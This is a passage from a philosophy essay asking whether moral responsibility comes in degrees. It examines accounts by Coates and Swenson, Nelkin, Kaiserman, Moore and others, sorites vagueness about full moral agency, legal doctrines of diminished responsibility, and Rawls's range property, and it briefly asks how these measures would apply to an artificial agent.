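Siscoe then applies the tests to virtue words. Suppose Mark has told four white lies this week and Susan has told two. Susan is more honest, but it would be odd to ask someone to point to the honest one. If Susan had told none, the request would be fine. "Completely honest" is also good English, and an intelligence agency can reject a candidate who concealed an earlier marriage by saying it needs someone honest. "Just" gives similar results. Siscoe concludes that both words are absolute, so only a perfectly honest person is honest. On this view, calling a friend honest in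 everyday talk is useful but strictly false, like calling a stadium empty with a few hundred people in it.

The linguists Assaf Toledo and Galit Sassoon have questioned whether absolute adjectives work like this. People call a kitchen knife clean if it has no food on it, but they hold a scalpel to a much stricter standard. So the standard for "clean" seems to shift with the object, as the standard for "long" does. Siscoe replies that "clean" always means perfectly clean, and that people tolerate looser uses when the difference doesn't matter.

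The same reply makes the theory hard to test on honesty. If an ordinary friend counts as honest in almost every conversation, Swanton and Russell can say that this is what the word means, and that the intelligence agency is asking for something special. The pointing test is better evidence, but it depends on how a few sentences sound, and not everyone will agree that a single white lie makes Mark the dishonest one of the pair. Siscoe also concedes that "completely generous" and "completely courageous" sound wrong, so some virtue words may be relative. In that case a person could have courage without having it perfectly, even if nobody could be imperfectly honest.

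Even if "honest" is absolute, people still differ in honesty. Susan is more honest than Mark on every view except the strictest Stoic one. The linguistic argument challenges the further claim that Susan is honest, but less honest than someone who never lies.

### Is "responsible" like "straight" or like "bent"?

Siscoe's tests extend easily to the word "responsible", which Siscoe does not discuss. Suppose a fire damages a flat. Dana left a pan on the hob, and her flatmate Lee had taken the battery out of the smoke alarm to use in a torch. Both are to blame, Dana more so. If the landlord asks them to point to the person responsible for the damage, they may well answer that they both are. They could single out Dana if Lee had played no part. Unlike "long", "responsible" on its own also has no obvious cut-off that changes with context, so it looks like an absolute adjective.

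However, "responsible" seems to depend on the opposite end of the scale from "honest". A door that is slightly ajar isn't closed, but Lee cannot truthfully say that he isn't responsible for the damage, because he is responsible for some of it. On this analysis, "responsible" behaves like "open" or "bent", for which any amount is enough, so someone who is partly responsible is responsible, just as a door that is partly open is open. "Fully responsible" then marks the top of the scale, and "partly responsible" covers everything between the two ends. A person could accept everything Siscoe says about honesty and still believe in partial responsibility.

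The evidence is mixed. If the landlord asked Lee whether he was responsible, "only partly" would be a natural reply, which suggests that a plain "yes" would overstate his responsibility. But "partly" can mean either that Lee is less blameworthy than he might have been or merely that he was one of two people who contributed. Dana and Lee are also both adults, so the way people talk about them shows that responsibility for one outcome can be partial, but leaves open whether a being without full moral agency can be responsible for anything.

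### How much of the premise stands

Aristotle thought it beyond dispute that some people are more just than others, and a modern Stoic can agree, so the premise is safe as a claim about how people compare. Constantinescu and colleagues need the stronger claim that someone can truly have a virtue and yet have less of it than another person, since they compare partial responsibility with being virtuous to some extent. This is probably Aristotle's view too. Reed shows that it fits the rest of Aristotle's ethics, and Aspasius's argument against it fails, although the argument for it from heroic virtue rests on a short and obscure passage.

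But on the scale that Reed defends, even the lowest degree of virtue requires practical wisdom. The child at the harbour falls outside the scale, because her natural bravery is a different trait from virtue. Aristotelian virtue is therefore a good model for degrees of responsibility among adults, but a much weaker one for a being that has not yet become a full moral agent.

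## If virtue comes in degrees, does responsibility?

Degrees of responsibility do not match degrees of virtue. Suppose a man cheats elderly people out of their savings. He plans each fraud for weeks, knows what the loss will do to his victims, and acts under no pressure. He has almost no virtue, but he is fully responsible for what he does. A generous and honest bank clerk who processes one of his forged letters, with no reason to suspect it, is not responsible for the theft.

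The argument is weak, then, if it rests only on the fact that virtue comes in degrees. Temperature comes in degrees and being a square does not, but neither fact bears on whether responsibility does. The argument needs some further similarity between virtue and responsibility.

Constantinescu and colleagues tie praise and blame to virtue and vice in their paper on children and robots. A swindler's great vice would then explain why he deserves so much blame. But his vice shows how bad his character is, not how responsible he is for what he did. A man with one small vice can be as fully responsible for a petty lie as the swindler is for a fraud. The view also leaves out people who act from neither virtue nor vice, such as a gambler who knows he should stop, wants to stop and gives in. Most people would blame him to some extent.

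Someone might object that a thoroughly vicious man can no longer see why cheating is wrong, and so is not fully responsible. Coates and Swenson (2012), in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, discuss a similar worry about racists, who can seem blind to the reasons for treating people as equals. They answer that a person's history matters. If a man dulled his own moral sense through years of hateful thoughts, when he could easily have recognised the reasons against them, his blindness now does little to reduce his responsibility. Aristotle's unjust man, who cannot call back the stone he threw, is in much the same position. Coates and Swenson accept that a racist in the American South before the Civil War was somewhat less responsible for his attitudes than a racist is today, because his surroundings hid the relevant reasons from him. The swindler therefore remains a good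 counterexample as long as he brought his vice on himself.

### Graded conditions and a graded status

The argument from the four conditions does not depend on the analogy, but it still has the gap that the fairground ride brought out. An exam shows what could fill it, because the marks that decide who passes can also separate a distinction from a bare pass. Let x stand for how well an agent meets the conditions, from 0 to 1, and R(x) for how responsible the agent is. At least three relations between them are possible:

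- Pass mark only: R(x) is 0 below a threshold t and 1 from t upwards.
- Pass mark with grades: R(x) is 0 below t, and from t upwards it rises with x.
- Sliding scale: there is no threshold, and R(x) rises as soon as x is above 0.

The premise that an entity can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree concerns only x. It fits all three.

The best defence of the analogy uses virtue as a precedent for degrees of responsibility, not as a measure of them. On Reed's reading of Aristotle, a person needs both good habits and sound judgement to be virtuous at all, but people who meet this threshold can be more or less virtuous. Responsibility also has several parts that an agent needs together, and some of them overlap with the parts of virtue, since both involve noticing the facts of a situation and judging what they mean morally. It would not be surprising if responsibility also had degrees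 above its threshold. The swindler is no objection to this version, which compares only the structure of virtue and responsibility, not how much of each a person has.

The overlap has limits. If only a practically wise agent could meet the knowledge and deliberation conditions, the swindler would fail them because he lacks good ends, and so would escape blame. Virtue and responsibility must therefore share a weaker ability, one that a person can have and misuse.

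If virtue comes in degrees, then a moral status need not be all or nothing. This doesn't prove that responsibility comes in degrees, because one moral status might have degrees while another has only a threshold. To show that responsibility has degrees, one has to look at how people judge it.

### Marcia and Thomas

Coates and Swenson begin with two broken promises. Marcia promises to collect a friend from the airport but does not turn up. She later admits that she has been suffering from bouts of depression, serious though not disabling, and had trouble getting off the couch that day. On a later trip, Thomas breaks the same promise. He says he knew he ought to go, but one of his favourite films was on television and he did not feel like it.

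Most people would soften towards Marcia and stay angry with Thomas. Yet Marcia does not seem fully excused, since she knew about the promise and knew she had good reason to keep it. Thomas did the same wrong with the same result, so the seriousness of the wrong cannot explain the difference in how people react. It seems that two people can both be responsible, but one more than the other.

Coates and Swenson build on Fischer and Ravizza's account of reasons-responsiveness, which explains why Marcia and Thomas are both responsible at all. Fischer and Ravizza divide the ability to respond to reasons into receptivity, which is recognising reasons, and reactivity, which is acting on them. Their standard for receptivity is fairly demanding. Someone who sees a price of $1,000 as a reason not to buy a ticket for an American football final, but sees no such reason at $1,001 or $2,000, has not grasped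 what the reason is. Their standard for reactivity is very low. A person meets it if, reasoning in the way she actually did, she would act on a sufficient reason to act differently in at least one possible situation. Marcia and Thomas both meet this standard. Even in her depressed state, Marcia would leave the flat if it caught fire, or if a reliable caller offered her a million dollars to go out for an hour.

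Fischer and Ravizza hold that an agent is responsible once it meets a threshold, and that above the threshold blameworthiness varies but responsibility does not. Coates and Swenson keep the threshold but hold that responsibility itself varies above it.

The disagreement is partly about words, since both sides can say that Thomas deserves more blame than Marcia. But blameworthiness also depends on how serious the wrong is, and their wrongs are equally serious. Anyone who thinks that only blameworthiness comes in degrees still needs a name for whatever makes Thomas more blameworthy, and "degree of responsibility" is the natural one.

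The threshold for responsibility on this view is also well below full moral agency. In another of Coates and Swenson's examples, Alexandra, who is 14, and Davis, who is 37, have each robbed a convenience store. Either would have walked away if they had noticed the security cameras, so they seem equally ready to act on reasons of that kind. But Alexandra has less experience of life and a weaker grasp of how much moral reasons matter, so she is responsible for the robbery, but less so than Davis. This supports the wide reading of the 2022 argument, but only for agents that meet the threshold. A being that recognises no moral reasons is not responsible at all, whatever its other abilities.

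### Two levels in Kant

Kant's writings contain a similar division. In the *Critique of Pure Reason*, he discusses a man who tells a malicious lie. The man's temperament, circumstances and past life may explain the lie, but Kant holds that the lie is "entirely his fault" at the moment he tells it. In the later *Metaphysics of Morals*, he says that the degree to which an action can be imputed to someone, meaning credited or charged to them, depends on the size of the obstacles they had to overcome. Rescuing a stranger earns a man more merit if it requires great sacrifice. Someone who does wrong after cool deliberation is more culpable than someone who does wrong while agitated.

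The Kant scholar Claudia Blöser reconciles these passages by assigning them to different levels. In her view, accountability, the standing of a person to whom others can impute actions, is all or nothing, while praise and blame for particular actions come in degrees. A child's ability to act rationally grows gradually, but once it passes a threshold, others can regard the child as a full person. Her argument is partly moral, since people do not want others to question their standing as persons too easily.

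*Kant and Degrees of Responsibility* argues against her proposal at both levels. People can be slow to question anyone's standing and still judge that a 14-year-old who steals a chicken is less responsible than an adult who does. Kant's theory of freedom also seems to leave no room for obstacles of different sizes. He places free choice outside space, time and experience, where natural causes cannot affect it. If a thief has taken a drug that weakens his self-control but still chooses freely, on this theory he chooses with complete freedom. An observer also could not tell how large the obstacle was, because experience reveals only natural causes.

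These are serious problems for Kant, but they arise from his metaphysics. A philosopher who thinks that choices are part of the natural world can keep the two levels, as Fischer and Ravizza in effect do. A modest version of Blöser's moral point also still holds. It may be wise to treat everyone above some line as a full person, even if people just above and just below it differ only slightly in ability. That is a reason to adopt a practice, but it does not show that a child becomes accountable overnight.

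### How close the agent came

If responsibility has grades, something must determine them. Coates and Swenson look to possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might have been. For reactivity, their measure works as follows:

1. Hold fixed the kind of reasoning that produced the act, such as Marcia's depressed reasoning.
2. Consider the possible worlds in which that reasoning meets a sufficient reason to act differently and the agent acts on it.
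3. Find the one most similar to the actual world.
4. The more similar it is, the more responsible the agent is.

Thomas would have gone to the airport if he had felt slightly less lazy or the television had been duller. It would have taken something like a fire or a fortune to move Marcia. So the nearest world in which she acts on a good reason is more distant than his, and Coates and Swenson think this is what people mean when they say keeping the promise was harder for her.

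Similarity between possible worlds depends on more than how many facts they share. If a climber reaches the top of a cliff, a world in which he falls to his death is closer to the actual one than a world in which he falls but gravity fails just long enough to carry him to the top, even though he also reaches the top in the second. Receptivity is measured separately, by the range of reasons an agent recognises and how intelligible the pattern is. A man with little money who thinks $1,000 is too much for a football ticket but $500 is acceptable shows a less intelligible pattern than one who thinks both are too much. Coates and Swenson do not say how to combine receptivity and reactivity into a single degree.

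The measure for reactivity has trouble with devoted wrongdoers. Suppose Thomas loved the film so much that only a fire would have moved him. The nearest world in which he goes out is now as distant as Marcia's, so the measure should reduce his responsibility as much as hers, even though loving a film is no excuse.

The philosopher Alex Kaiserman suggests comparing two distances instead. Let w be the distance to the nearest world in which the agent wants to choose differently, and c the distance to the nearest world in which the agent wants to and does. The degree is w/c. If the film-lover's nearest world of either kind is 8 units away, his degree is 8/8, or 1, because only his not wanting to go keeps him at home. If the nearest world in which Marcia wants to go is 2 units away, but the nearest in which she wants to and does is 8 units away, her degree is 2/8, or 0.25. These numbers are invented,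 and nobody has a method for finding real ones, but the ratio correctly gives the film-lover a higher degree than Marcia.

Luck causes another difficulty. Suppose a gas leak next door nearly set Marcia's building alight that evening. A world in which she leaves the flat would then be close to the actual one, and she would count as more responsible for missing the airport run, which is absurd. Coates and Swenson hold that facts causally isolated from the act should not affect the comparison. That would exclude the gas leak, but it also makes it hard to explain why the world with the fire was so distant. Marcia's degree of responsibility seems to depend on how strong a reason she needed to leave, however likely that reason was to arise.

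### How hard it was to act well

In *Difficulty and Degrees of Moral Praiseworthiness and Blameworthiness*, Nelkin (2016) argues that praise and blame depend partly on how difficult the right act was and how much sacrifice it required. She denies that a measure of reasons-responsiveness can capture difficulty, even one as fine-grained as Coates and Swenson's. An example shows why one might agree. A volunteer carries an injured hiker for nine miles and gives up shortly before the tenth. If she had glimpsed the road, she would have had reason to go on, and she would have done so. She came very close to succeeding, but going on would still have been exhausting, and coming so close does not make her failure as blameworthy as Thomas's.

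Difficulty does not always lessen blame. *Difficulty & quality of will* (Hartford, 2022) collects cases in which it affects blame differently. In the Swedish film *Force Majeure*, an avalanche seems about to hit a restaurant terrace, and a father runs away from his wife and two young children. A waiter who runs faces the same danger, but the children's mother can fairly resent only the father. In another case, which Hartford takes from the philosopher von Kriegstein, a dying boy asks his father to chop down a tree and build a bonfire, and asks his mother to hit two home runs in a softball game. Both tasks are difficult, and both parents fail. The father seems blameworthy because only unwillingness could have stopped him, whereas the mother may have failed because she was so desperate to succeed.

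A third case is closer to Thomas. A woman misses a friend's piano recital on a fine evening because she finds it a terrible strain to do things for her friends. Going would have taken great effort, but only because she does not care enough about them, so the difficulty does not even partly excuse her.

Hartford concludes that difficulty lessens blame only to the extent that it casts doubt on whether the agent lacked proper concern for others. If a snowstorm had stopped the trains, someone who cared about the friend could still have missed the recital. Nelkin considers a related idea, that a hard task merely lets observers see how much a person cares. Someone could do an easy good deed and a hard one with equal concern, and deserve equal praise for both.

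The appeal to concern handles these cases better than difficulty alone. Its answer about Marcia is less obvious, because depression can dull a person's concern for her friends as well as her energy. Hartford distinguishes difficult circumstances that produce a bad attitude from bad attitudes that produce difficulty, and thinks that only the circumstances can lessen blame. She uses this distinction to explain when moral ignorance excuses, but it would also let Marcia's illness lessen her blame, since the illness came before any loss of concern. It would not excuse the recital-goer or Thomas, because their indifference came before the difficulty.

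### The quality of the agent's reasons

Hannah Tierney argues that measures based on difficulty are incomplete, because a person's degree of responsibility also depends on the quality of her reasons for acting. Suppose two more friends could each have driven to the airport as easily as Thomas. One stays at home to comfort a neighbour who is in tears, and the other because he enjoys the thought of the traveller waiting in the cold. The two friends differ in their reasons but not in difficulty or distance.

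Reasons also affect praise. Arpaly opens *Moral Worth* with Flaubert's Madame Bovary, who for a time sews clothes for the poor, sends firewood to women in childbirth and lets tramps eat soup in her kitchen. Yet Flaubert does not admire her for these good deeds and calls her charity excessive.

It is less clear that reasons of this kind change how responsible someone is. The spiteful friend seems to have done something worse than Thomas did, and the friend who comforted her neighbour may have done little or nothing wrong. But each could be fully responsible for what they did, in which case the quality of their reasons would affect how much blame or praise they deserve but not how responsible they are. Of the proposed measures, Tierney's is the easiest for Fischer and Ravizza to accept as a measure of blameworthiness alone.

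### The cake and the neuroscientist

Michael Moore, a philosopher of law, comes closest to measuring how strong a reason Marcia needed. He thinks that people who act on their strongest desire are fully responsible, and that doubts arise only when they fail to. Their responsibility then depends on how much stronger their desire to choose differently would have had to be for them to do so, and on how firmly they would have had to hold the resulting intention to carry it out. The larger the increase they needed, the less responsible they are. How easily the stronger desire could have come about does not matter, so a near miss with a gas leak makes no difference to this measure.

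Kaiserman objects to Moore's measure with a variant of Frankfurt's story about Jones and Black. Alan wants above all to keep to his diet, but he chooses to eat a slice of cake and is highly responsible for doing so. Kaiserman then adds a neuroscientist who is watching Alan's brain. If Alan began to feel a strong desire to refuse the cake, she would stimulate his neurons to make him choose it anyway. He never feels that desire, so she does nothing. Her presence surely doesn't change how responsible Alan is. But with her there, no desire, however strong, would have led him to refuse the cake, so by Moore's measure he is hardly responsible at all.

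Moore can borrow a repair from the philosopher David Lewis. The repair is to ask what a stronger desire would have produced if Alan's own brain had kept the features it had. This excludes the neuroscientist, who would have had to change those features. Kaiserman answers by moving the obstacle inside Alan. Suppose he has a dormant compulsive disorder that played no part in his choice, but that a strong desire to refuse the cake would have awakened. Keeping his brain as it was means keeping the disorder, so even the repaired measure counts him as barely responsible. Yet he ate the cake for his own reasons, as anyone might. (Coates and Swenson are less exposed to this case, because they hold fixed the reasoning that actually produced the act, and the disorder was not part of it.)

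Kaiserman concludes that responsibility depends on what actually caused the act. Causes can contribute to an effect in different proportions, much as co-authors can contribute more or less to the same book. In his view, an agent is responsible for an act to the extent that it was caused by reasons for it and the absence of reasons against it. The agent is fully responsible if these were the whole cause, and partly responsible if other factors also contributed.

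The part about absences, which Kaiserman takes from the philosopher Carolina Sartorio, lets him distinguish people who act for the same reason. Alan and Betty both eat cake because they want some. Alan would have stopped if someone had poisoned it, so the absence of poison is one of the causes of his eating. Betty has a pathological relationship with food and would have eaten it regardless, so the absence of poison did not help cause hers, and she is less responsible. The same approach explains the cases of Marcia and Thomas. Depression partly caused Marcia to stay at home, whereas Thomas stayed for the film and because nothing he cared about more was at stake.

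Moore and Kaiserman also disagree about a child who resists eating one marshmallow now in order to get two later. On Moore's account, she is fully responsible for waiting if she most wants the two marshmallows. Kaiserman allows that she may be only partly responsible if a distraction or a different-coloured marshmallow would have led her to give in. This seems the better verdict on a young child, but it also reveals the main weakness of Kaiserman's account. Applying it requires deciding whether the marshmallow's colour was a cause of her waiting or a background condition, a problem Kaiserman acknowledges, and then working out how much the colour contributed.

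His account also makes responsibility a matter of degree. Any contribution from reasons yields some responsibility, and the reasons need not be moral ones. A dog that leaves a steak alone because its owner is watching might therefore be slightly responsible. Requiring some grasp of moral reasons, as Fischer and Ravizza do, would rule this out but bring back a threshold.

### Is resentment fine enough?

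These measures all treat responsibility as a fact about the agent, which blame ought to match. Some philosophers influenced by Strawson instead hold that people are responsible because resentment and similar attitudes towards them are appropriate, much as a joke might be funny because it merits amusement. Shawn Wang has raised what he calls the "granularity challenge" against this view. Carty (2025) sets out the challenge and tries to answer it in *Revisiting Response-Dependent Responsibility*.

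In Wang's example, Heru and Henry both steal from Ann. Heru is very slightly less able than Henry to understand and respond to moral demands, so he is very slightly less responsible. Ann can resent an adult thief more than a small child, but her feelings don't vary finely enough to match the difference between Heru and Henry. If responsibility varies more finely than appropriate resentment can, then resentment cannot be what makes people responsible.

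The challenge assumes that responsibility comes in degrees, so it does not threaten that claim. But a philosopher confident in the Strawsonian view could reverse the argument and conclude that if responsibility depends on resentment, and resentment has only a few distinguishable levels, then responsibility comes in only a few broad bands.

Carty replies that emotions come in finer degrees than they seem to. An emotion includes bodily feelings, patterns of attention and tendencies to act, and each can vary by small amounts. In fear, for example, the tendency to flee varies closely with the size and speed of the threat and the distance to safety. Resentment can vary similarly because it expresses concern about other people's good or ill will, and that concern comes in fine degrees. Carty's main example is parents' attitude to a growing child, which Strawson described as a constantly shifting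 compromise between managing the child and resenting or thanking the child as they would an adult. Parents hold back part of their resentment, but less of it as the child matures. Carty therefore proposes that someone is blameworthy to the degree that they are an appropriate target of resentment.

This shows that resentment can change gradually, but not that Ann could detect the difference between Heru and Henry. Parents have years to adjust to a child they know well, whereas Ann has only one theft by each man to go on. Carty claims only that differences in attitude can sometimes match small differences in people's abilities, which is probably true but leaves many cases like Ann's unresolved.

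### What the measures require of a machine

Suppose the artificial agent controlling the sluice opens the gate and drowns the sheep. An investigator would need different information for each measure of its responsibility.

| Measure | What the investigator would need to know |
|---|---|
| Closeness to acting well (Coates and Swenson) | How different things would have had to be for the agent to keep the gate shut for a good reason, and which reasons it recognises |
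| Strength of desire (Moore) | Whether it has desires and intentions, and how much stronger they would have had to be |
| Difficulty and sacrifice (Nelkin) | Whether anything takes effort or costs the agent something it values |
| Quality of reasons (Tierney) | Which reasons it really acted on, as opposed to those it gives afterwards |
| Causal contribution (Kaiserman) | How much of the decision came from reasons, and how much from other causes, such as a faulty sensor |
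| Appropriate resentment (Carty) | Whether it can show good or ill will that would make resentment fitting |

Closeness is probably the easiest to test. Engineers could run copies of the same system hundreds of times while changing one detail, such as the number of sheep or the presence of a child in the field. Nobody can do this with Marcia. But the results would show only when the agent keeps the gate shut, not whether it treats an animal's death as a reason or merely reacts to the word "sheep" in its instructions.

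Difficulty is the most awkward measure to apply to artificial agents. A decision that takes more computation is not obviously harder for a machine in the way that getting off the couch was harder for Marcia. If nothing is ever an effort or a sacrifice for an artificial agent, it can never get the allowance made for her. If it were responsible at all, it would have less excuse than most people do.

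## Why is it hard to say where full moral agency begins?

Constantinescu and colleagues found no formula for the point at which full moral agency begins. That point is hard to identify even for a single condition, let alone for all four combined.

Suppose 1,001 sluice keepers stand in a row, numbered from 1,000 down to 0. Keeper 1,000 knows what a normal adult knows about rivers, animals and other people. Each keeper after her knows very slightly less, and keeper 0 knows as little as a newborn baby. Let M(n) mean that keeper n is a full moral agent. Then one can argue:

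1. M(1,000).
2. For every n from 1 to 1,000, if M(n), then M(n − 1), because such a small loss of knowledge can't change anyone's standing.
3. So M(0).

This conclusion is absurd, and the argument for it is a version of the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) traces it to Eubulides, a philosopher of the fourth century BC. One grain of wheat is not a heap, and adding one grain never seems to turn something that isn't a heap into one, so a million grains are not a heap either. The keepers' argument also works backwards. If keeper 0 is not a full moral agent, and a tiny gain in knowledge can't turn anyone into a full moral agent, then neither keeper 1,000 nor any normal adult is one.

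Not knowing a single fact, such as whether there are sheep in the field, can excuse a keeper for one act, but the second step concerns only her general standing. The row has some basis in real life, since every adult went through something like it while growing up.

### A hidden line, no single line, or degrees of truth

Philosophers called epistemicists reject the second step. They think vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can locate. If they are right, the row contains a last full moral agent, perhaps keeper 412, and keeper 411 is not one. Timothy Williamson, who defends this view, holds that how people use a word fixes its boundary, but nobody knows enough about that use to work out where the boundary falls. Someone who called keeper 412 a full moral agent would be right only by luck, because keeper 411 would have seemed to qualify just as well.

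If epistemicists are right, a correct formula may exist, but nobody could recognise it. Even they admit that their view is hard to believe. It also implies that which keeper is the last full moral agent depends on how English speakers use words, which is an odd basis for anyone's moral standing.

Supervaluationists think instead that usage leaves the boundary open. On their view, there are many acceptable ways to make "full moral agent" precise, which might put the line at keeper 412, 500 or 587. A statement is true if it is true on all of them and false if it is false on all of them. So it is true that keeper 1,000 is a full moral agent and false that keeper 0 is, but for keeper 500 it is neither. "Some keeper is the last full moral agent" is true, because every way of drawing the line makes some keeper the last, yet it is not true of any particular keeper that he is the last. Many people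 find this hard to accept. If supervaluationists are right, anyone who used a formula to put the line at keeper 500 would be choosing how to use the term rather than discovering where full moral agency begins.

A third group of philosophers holds that truth comes in degrees. Suppose "keeper n is a full moral agent" is true to degree n/1,000. On a standard rule from the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz, if A is true to degree a and B to a lower degree b, then "if A, then B" is true to degree 1 − (a − b). Every step from one keeper to the next is then 0.999 true. This explains why each step looks convincing, even though the small shortfalls add up over a thousand steps and lead from a complete truth to a complete falsehood. Critics ask what could make a statement 0.6 true rather than 0.58.

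Degrees of truth measure how well a description fits, not how responsible someone is, so a believer in partial responsibility can't rely on them. If it is 0.6 true that keeper 600 is a full moral agent, then the phrase "full moral agent" fits her fairly well. It doesn't follow that she is 60 per cent responsible for the sheep.

Supervaluationists also face the problem of higher-order vagueness. They divide the row into clear moral agents, borderline cases and clear non-agents. But the borderline cases seem to have no sharp boundaries either, so supervaluationists now have two lines to draw instead of one. It is unclear whether degrees of truth avoid this problem, because some keeper would still have to be the last one for whom "is a full moral agent" is completely true.

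On any of these views, we should expect Constantinescu and colleagues to find no formula, just as nobody has found one for "bald" or "heap". The lack of a formula is therefore poor evidence that responsibility comes in degrees, because a word can have a blurred boundary whether or not the things it applies to differ in any way that matters morally.

### Aristotle on perception

Aristotle noticed a similar difficulty about blame. In Book 2 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he says it is hard to determine how long one should be angry, with whom and on what provocation. People sometimes praise those who show too little anger as good-tempered, and sometimes praise angry people as manly. They blame someone who strays far from the right point, but not someone who strays slightly. Aristotle thinks reasoning cannot easily fix how far is too far. That depends on the particular circumstances, and "the decision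 rests with perception".

A good cook can taste that a soup is too salty without knowing which grain of salt made it so. Similarly, an experienced teacher who met the keepers might be confident about keeper 900 and keeper 50 without being able to say where the change comes.

If the teacher had to judge every keeper in order, she would have to change her answer somewhere. The philosopher Diana Raffman suggests that when people change their answer, they also change their minds about the last few cases they passed. On this view, if the teacher refuses to call keeper 430 a full moral agent, she would now refuse keepers 431 and 432 as well, although she accepted them a moment ago. So she never finds two neighbours with a boundary between them. She could then judge particular cases well by perception without finding any line.

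Aristotle is discussing people who are clearly moral agents, and he asks only when their mistakes deserve blame. Using his remark to decide who is a moral agent extends it beyond his subject, although his reason, that so much depends on particulars, seems to apply there too.

### Lines in the criminal law

A jury has to reach a verdict even on a borderline case. In the seventeenth century, the English judge Matthew Hale recognised that insanity can be partial. Some people reason well about most subjects but not about others, and some are only partly disordered. Hale nevertheless held that partial insanity excused no offence. His Scottish contemporary George Mackenzie argued in 1678 that, since the law spared the completely insane from all punishment, it should proportionately reduce the punishment of people whose reason was merely clouded.

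Scottish juries later found a way to do this. When the penalty was death, they could convict a disturbed defendant but recommend him to the Crown for mercy. In 1867 the judge Lord Deas went further at the trial of Alexander Dingwall, who had killed his wife. He told the jurors that although Dingwall's state of mind fell short of insanity, they could treat it as an extenuating circumstance and convict him of culpable homicide instead of murder. According to The Bellman's *Murder* (2023), a local account of the case, they did so, and Dingwall received ten years' penal servitude. Lawyers now call this doctrine diminished responsibility.

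A middle verdict can also affect how jurors see the evidence. In *Muir v HM Advocate*, a 1933 Scottish appeal, the trial judge had not told the jury that it could convict of culpable homicide on this ground. Lord Sands said the jurors might have viewed the defendant's mental weakness quite differently if they had known that accepting it would not mean acquitting him of a brutal crime.

Parliament brought the doctrine into English law in section 2 of the Homicide Act 1957. Phillips, in *Diminished Responsibility and Intoxication*, suggests that its Scottish origin may be one reason English courts have had trouble with it. Under the Act, a killer was guilty of manslaughter, not murder, if an abnormality of mind had "substantially impaired" his mental responsibility. In *R v Campbell*, a man had killed a hitchhiker, and evidence on appeal showed that epileptic seizures had damaged the frontal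 lobes of his brain. The damage made it much harder for him to control his emotions and to grasp the significance of what he was doing. Neither full blame nor a complete excuse seems right for him. But "substantially" is vague, and the Act did not specify how much impairment was enough.

The defence applies only to murder. A burglar with the same brain damage as the killer could not use it, although his abilities would be no better. Most US jurisdictions recognise only one partial excuse, for killing in the heat of passion, according to Johnston and Leahey's *Psychosis, Heat of Passion, and Diminished Responsibility*. The legal scholar Stephen Morse has long argued for something broader. His *Excusing and The New Excuse Defenses* (1998) defends a general doctrine of partial excuse, and he has proposed a verdict of "guilty but partially responsible". *Imperfect Insanity and Diminished Responsibility*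 makes the narrower proposal of a fourth verdict for defendants with mental disabilities, in addition to guilty, not guilty, and not guilty by reason of insanity. It argues that the abilities needed for criminal responsibility lie on a spectrum and that the present options lead to excessive punishment and sometimes arbitrary verdicts.

These proposals reduce the difference between neighbouring verdicts, but they require jurors to separate full from partial responsibility as well as partial responsibility from none. The change may still be worthwhile, since a mistake about a borderline defendant would be less serious.

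Age limits are more abrupt. The age of criminal responsibility is 10 in England and Wales, 12 in Scotland and 14 in Germany. Prosecutors can charge an 11-year-old who burns down a barn just south of the Scottish border, but not if she does it a few miles further north, although her grasp of right and wrong is the same in both places. Until 1998, English courts softened their limit by presuming that a child aged 10 to 13 was incapable of crime unless the prosecution proved that she knew her act was seriously wrong.

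There are good practical reasons for a fixed age. It lets parents and police know in advance which children can be prosecuted, spares young children a trial about the state of their minds, and prevents courts from treating similar children differently because one judge is stricter than another. These reasons would apply just as well if children matured gradually, so they justify drawing a line somewhere within a reasonable range but don't show that morality contains one. Michael Moore takes the same view of adults. He thinks that criminal courts give yes-or-no verdicts on a capacity that varies continuously, and that deciding where "won't" ends and "can't" begins is somewhat arbitrary.

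### Equal status above a minimum

The best case for a moral threshold comes from political philosophy. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) asks how people can have equal basic rights when they don't have any natural ability to the same degree. His answer is that these rights rest on a range property, which depends on something that varies but which everything within a certain range has equally. His example is being inside a circle. A point near the edge is just as much inside the circle as the point at its centre.

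Rawls thinks moral personality is a property of this kind. A moral person is capable of having a conception of her own good and a sense of justice, which is a normally effective desire to act on principles of justice. People have these capacities to different degrees. A judge with an exceptional sense of justice may deserve a position that requires it, but she has no greater claim to basic liberty than anyone else. Rawls sets the minimum low enough for the overwhelming majority of human beings to meet it. He admits that the idea of moral personality is especially vague, but warns against confusing this vagueness with the view that basic rights should vary with ability.

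Full moral agency could work the same way. Two normal adults who differ in foresight and self-control would then be equally full moral agents, though one might be more responsible for a particular act. This would explain why people resist the idea that a shrewd neighbour has higher moral standing than a slow one.

Many philosophers reject Rawls's argument, and Andersson (2022) sets out their objections in *Distributive justice, social cooperation, and the basis of equality*. Ian Carter objects that Rawls gives no independent reason for choosing this range property over others. Richard Arneson finds no plausible reason for ignoring differences above the minimum. Thomas Christiano adds that if a capacity matters because it is valuable, more of it should matter more.

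Andersson replies that the critics overlook how narrow Rawls's subject is. For Rawls, distributive justice concerns fair terms of cooperation, so it makes sense to give equal standing to everyone able to cooperate. Andersson also argues that differences above the minimum depend largely on luck, which should not affect anyone's moral status.

This is a reasonable defence of equal rights, but much of it doesn't apply to blame. If a defendant has poor self-control through bad luck, the bad luck is a reason to blame him less, not to ignore his poor self-control. Rawls also counts infants as moral persons because they have the potential to develop the two capacities, but nobody thinks infants deserve blame. Like the height limit at the fairground, the circle shows only that responsibility could be an all-or-nothing status, and we would need a separate argument to show that it is.

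### Goofus and Gallant

In *Hell and Vagueness*, Theodore Sider (2002) argues against sharp lines by considering a traditional picture in which God sends everyone either to Heaven or to Hell, which is much worse. He asks what standard a just God could use. Suppose it were the number of obscenities a person has uttered, and that for every number in the relevant range, someone has uttered exactly that many. Then for some number N, people with N obscenities would go to Hell and people with N − 1 would go to Heaven. This would be monstrous, because justice forbids treating people very differently when they are very similar in the relevant respects.

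A more serious standard, such as faith, does no better. Sider imagines a series of people, each very slightly less faithful than the one before. At some point in the series, Gallant goes to Heaven and his neighbour Goofus goes to Hell. *Hell, Vagueness, and Justice* (2008), a reply by other philosophers, points out that the traditional picture and the principle of justice do not conflict on their own, so Sider also needs the premise that any just standard comes in degrees or has borderline cases. That premise may be disputable in theology, but it seems safe for moral agency, since knowledge and the ability to deliberate plainly vary by small amounts.

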